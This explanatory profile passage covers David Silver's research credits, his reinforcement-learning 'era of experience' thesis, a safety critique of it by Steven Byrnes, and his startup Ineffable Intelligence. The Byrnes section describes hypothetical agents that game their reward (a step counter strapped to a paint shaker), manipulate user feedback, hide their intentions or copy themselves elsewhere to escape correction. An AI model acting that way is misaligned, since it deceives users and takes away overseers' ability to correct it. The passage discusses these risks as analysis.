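The other is the Royal Academy of Engineering's Silver Medal. Cambridge Network's *Star engineers receive prestigious Academy Silver Medals* (2016) lists three winners for that year, including Hassabis, whose citation mentions AlphaGo, but not Silver. Silver may have received the medal in another year, or the profile may include an award that went to a colleague.

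### How the credit divides

The author lists of the main game papers give a more detailed picture than the prizes.

| Paper | Authors | Silver's position | Main colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 19 | Third, joint lead | Volodymyr Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 20 | First, joint lead | Aja Huang |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 17 | First, joint lead | Julian Schrittwieser, Karen Simonyan |
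| AlphaZero (2018) | 13 | First, joint lead | Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 42 | Last | Oriol Vinyals, Igor Babuschkin, Wojciech Czarnecki |
| MuZero (2020) | 12 | Last | Julian Schrittwieser, Ioannis Antonoglou, Thomas Hubert |

"Joint lead" here means that the paper marks Silver and the colleagues in that row as equal contributors.

AlphaGo is the strongest case for honouring Silver individually. The AlphaGo paper's contribution statement divides the work into search, neural networks, testing, management and advice, and writing, and Silver is the only author named under all five. He had also worked on computer Go the longest, since 2004.

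The Mensa Foundation overstates Silver's role by calling him AlphaGo's "primary developer". Huang, the equal contributor, had already written Erica, the Go program that won the 2010 Computer Olympiad, and he worked on AlphaGo's search, networks and testing. Besides Silver, seven people helped to build the search, and eleven helped to design and train the networks.

DQN is less suited to an individual award. Silver helped devise the approach and develop the algorithms, but Mnih is the first author, and the contribution statement does not list Silver among the project's managers. The Infosys announcement has a similar problem with AlphaGo Zero, since it says Silver developed the algorithm and doesn't mention Schrittwieser or Simonyan. The Royal Society's profile is more precise, saying that Silver "led" AlphaGo and AlphaZero but "co-led" the Atari work and AlphaStar.

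## Why did Silver leave DeepMind, and what does he do now?

Silver left DeepMind to try to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields, and he thinks programs that learn mainly from human data will not achieve it. He argued for this view in two papers with Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor.

### "Reward is enough"

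In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as ways of getting more reward. AI researchers had often given each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and his colleagues thought that an agent (anything that acts, such as a program or an animal) in a complex enough environment could develop all these abilities from a single reward.

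The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger. To do this well, it has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. It therefore needs perception, memory and social intelligence, though none of these is rewarded directly.

A programmer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it, for example by giving a point for every correct sentence. The hypothesis goes much further, implying that an agent would learn language even without a reward for talking, because talking to people helps it get whatever it is rewarded for. The choice of reward might then hardly matter. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and start a company to collect them.

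Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis came from Silver's own programs. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go researchers had treated as separate problems. But Silver and colleagues acknowledged that games are far narrower than the natural world, and they didn't guarantee how fast an agent would learn. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since one can always blame a failure on too simple an environment or too weak a learning method. Speed is also a practical problem, because a robot can't practise nearly as fast as a program playing board games against itself.

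*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a published reply, argues that intelligence involves balancing conflicting goals, so an agent should receive a separate reward for each instead of a single number. Suppose a delivery robot scores 9 for speed and 1 for safety on one route, and 5 for each on another. Both routes total 10, so a robot that receives only the total can't tell them apart. If its owner later decides that safety matters more, the robot has to learn again. Silver and his co-authors had pointed out that a single reward can combine several goals with different weights, but this works best when someone knows the right weights in advance.

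### The limits of human data

The 2021 paper also gave reasons to doubt that imitation is enough. For instance, a system that imitates recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton applied this argument to large language models, which first learn to predict human text.

They acknowledged that these models could handle a much wider range of tasks than earlier reinforcement learning programs. But they argued that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon would. Human data also can't include discoveries that nobody has made yet. They therefore wanted agents to learn mostly from experience, by acting and observing what happens, which produces better data as the agent improves.

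One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more using a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton expected such agents to learn continuously for months or years, rather than start afresh with each conversation. The agents would operate computers and laboratory equipment as well as exchange text, and might reason in ways humans don't. An AI trained to imitate people from 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits, and would have to test its ideas against the world to do better.

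Silver and Sutton would also prefer rewards that measure consequences, which they call "grounded" rewards. Developers often train language models on people's opinions of an answer, before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert might approve a cake recipe after reading it. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. Exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels could also be used as grounded rewards.

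They argued that relying on expert opinion limits how well a program can perform, since it can't learn a good strategy if the experts reject it. Kahn gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which human raters might have trained the program not to play.

### Letting users adjust the reward

An agent that optimizes one fixed measurement is not much use as a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggested a reward that depends on what the user wants. A neural network would select and combine measurements to suit the user's goal, then adjust the combination based on the user's feedback.

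Suppose a user asks for help getting fitter, and the reward is

r = w₁ × (thousands of steps) + w₂ × (hours of sleep)

With both weights at 1, a day with 9,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 15. A day with 12,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 17, so the agent encourages the user to walk more and sleep less. When the user complains of being tired, the system raises w₂ to 4. The first day now earns 33 and the second 32, so the agent changes its advice. The agent learns continuously from the measurements, and occasional feedback from the user corrects its goal.

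Silver and Sutton acknowledged that learning from experience would increase some risks. People have fewer chances to step in when an agent works by itself towards long-term goals, and an agent that doesn't think like a person may be harder to understand. They also mentioned job losses.

But Silver and Sutton also expected some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could gradually correct a bad reward, for example before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources, though Silver and Sutton said this did not guarantee perfect alignment with human goals. They also thought that AI might improve itself more slowly because physical experiments, such as drug trials, take time. This benefit would be much weaker in mathematics or software, where an agent can practise as fast as its computers allow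 because it needs no physical experiments, as with AlphaProof's hundred million proofs.

### Would the agent accept correction?

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, agrees that such agents are the likely future of powerful AI. But Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Silver and Sutton's plan for controlling them would fail, because a capable agent would find unwanted ways to raise its reward.

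In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent attaches the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter registers 100,000 steps on a day with 6 hours of sleep, the reward in the fitness example rises from 33 to 124. Any positive weight on steps leaves some incentive to cheat. He thinks that adjusting the weights can't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

The user would presumably complain about the paint shaker, and the system is supposed to respond to complaints. Byrnes answers that the agent can influence this feedback too. If its reward depends on the user appearing satisfied, it can gain by forcing or manipulating the user into giving the right signals.

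Byrnes accepts that developers can currently fix such problems by switching a system off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. It might then hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before anyone intervenes.

Even a perfect reward might not be enough, because many agents plan with a value function, whose estimates can be wrong in new situations. Training normally corrects these errors after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has escaped or rewritten its own reward.

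Byrnes is less worried about this in current language models, because they pick up much of their behaviour from human text, including ordinary kindness and respect for norms. An agent that learned only from experience would not get these by default. If he is right, giving up human data makes agents less safe, though it may also make them more capable.

One commenter on the post suggested that developers might have to solve reward cheating anyway before they could build extremely capable systems. Byrnes replied that he expected companies to fix the obvious cases without new ideas. He thought this would let them keep making progress without solving the problem for agents that can plan around a fix.

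His argument relies mostly on imagined cases, which do not prove that every reward of this kind would be dangerous, and he thinks a safe one probably exists. But he identifies a real gap in the proposal. Gradual correction works only if people notice a problem in time and can still change the agent, and Silver and Sutton did not explain how to ensure either.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, but Silver does not appear to have replied publicly. Silver had discussed the same idea in *Is Human Data Enough?*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode released in April 2025. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would respond to people's distress and stop making too many paperclips. He thought this might even make it safer than existing AI, but added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". Byrnes also notes that Silver has supported treating extinction risk from AI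 as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So Silver takes the danger seriously, but he has published only a sketch of a solution.

### The theorems of 2026

Silver and Sutton listed new theorems among the insights that existing human data cannot capture. In 2026, systems built on language models proved some major new theorems. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP..." (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, using a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model.

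These systems learned much of their mathematics from human writing and still discovered things that no human knew. At first sight, this seems to count against Silver's position.

But their developers also used a lot of reinforcement learning, which is especially effective in mathematics because a computer can often check the result. A reward for a correct proof is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, since it doesn't depend on whether an expert likes the approach. They had already described this kind of training as a possible start of the era of experience, citing AlphaProof and a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They can therefore count the 2026 proofs as a success for their forecast, though defenders of language models can also credit human data.

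Separating the two explanations would require giving the same problems to a model trained only on human text and to one trained without any. AlphaGo Zero provided part of this comparison for Go. Nothing similar exists for research mathematics, where a system without human data would first have to rediscover centuries of work.

The proofs are stronger evidence against the view that AI must discard human knowledge to surpass it. Kahn attributes this view to "reinforcement learning purists such as Silver". The 2025 essay is more moderate. It allows for some human data and says that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". Starting with human text clearly does not prevent a system from making major discoveries in mathematics, but it could still limit the system at some higher level, or in fields where results are harder to check.

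### Leaving DeepMind

Silver had some involvement with language models at DeepMind, and he co-authored the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, now Google's main commercial AI product. But he continued to argue for a different approach. On November 13, 2025, he gave a talk in Cambridge, *The Era of Experience*, about the "inevitable transition" away from human data. The talk's listing still gave DeepMind as his employer.

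Silver was on sabbatical in the months before his departure and never formally returned, according to Kahn. DeepMind told its staff in January 2026 that he had left. A person familiar with his thinking told Kahn that Silver saw superintelligence as the biggest unsolved problem in AI and wanted to return to the "awe and wonder" of working on the hardest problems.

This doesn't explain why he couldn't do that at DeepMind, where he led the reinforcement learning team. He most likely wanted an organization devoted entirely to his approach, which would be hard to get at a company whose main AI product is a language model. There is no sign of a public quarrel. Some of his colleagues from AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero had made a similar move, leaving to found Reflection AI, which also says it is pursuing superintelligence.

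### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build what he calls a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a system that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. It would have no initial training on human data and would not imitate people. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, one of the company's main investors, so their account is good evidence of Ineffable's aims, but not of its chances of success.

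The plan is more radical than the 2025 essay, in which language models could be part of the transition. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulated environment. But Silver and Sutton argued in the essay that language models overtook programs like AlphaZero because those programs never made the leap from simulations, with clear rules and rewards, to the messier real world. Ineffable will have to build a world rich enough to teach general abilities, or find a way for its system to learn quickly in the real world.

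Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025, according to records at Companies House, the British business registry. Silver became a director on January 16, 2026. About a month later, Rose no longer had significant control over the company's shares, and he stepped down as a director in July. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026), a spokesperson said that Rose was a friend who had helped get the company running, and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder. Rose calls himself a "founding advisor".

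In April 2026, Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5.1 billion. Kahn calls this Europe's largest ever seed round (the first major stage of investment in a new company). Sequoia and Lightspeed Ventures led the round. Flying Fish, a Seattle venture capital firm, was the first investor. One of its partners, Heather Gorham, had approached Silver in early 2024, partly so that the firm could invest early if he ever left DeepMind.

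The British government also invested through its Sovereign AI fund. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the investment would help make Britain an "AI maker" as well as a user of AI built elsewhere. Silver has pledged to give away all the proceeds from his shares.

In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud, part of Silver's former employer, to supply its computing power using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Kahn dates the announcement to July, but *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) both reported it on June 16.

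In September, the company announced six "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind. Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of them founded the company. The title of cofounder appears to reflect their seniority.

| "Cofounder" | Earlier work | Role at Ineffable |
|---|---|---|
| Junhyuk Oh | AlphaStar and learned learning rules at DeepMind | Reinforcement learning |
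| Wojciech Czarnecki | AlphaStar and teams of agents at DeepMind | Science |
| Chris Apps | AlphaStar and research management at DeepMind | "Mission acceleration" |
| Lasse Espeholt | Weather prediction at DeepMind | Computing and engineering strategy |
| Alexandre Laterre | Head of research at the AI company InstaDeep | Research engineering |
| Heather Gorham | Partner at Flying Fish | Computing, fundraising and operations |

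Oh's appointment may be the best clue to the company's methods. Kahn takes it as a sign that Ineffable will use AI to improve reinforcement learning itself, as Oh and Silver did at DeepMind with a program that developed its own learning rule. If this works, it could speed up learning, which the 2021 paper did not guarantee would be fast. It would also make the company's approach to safety more important, because people would design less of the system.

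As of early December 2026, Ineffable does not appear to have published a research paper, released a product or issued a safety policy. It has not publicly explained how it would choose the superlearner's reward or how people could correct it.
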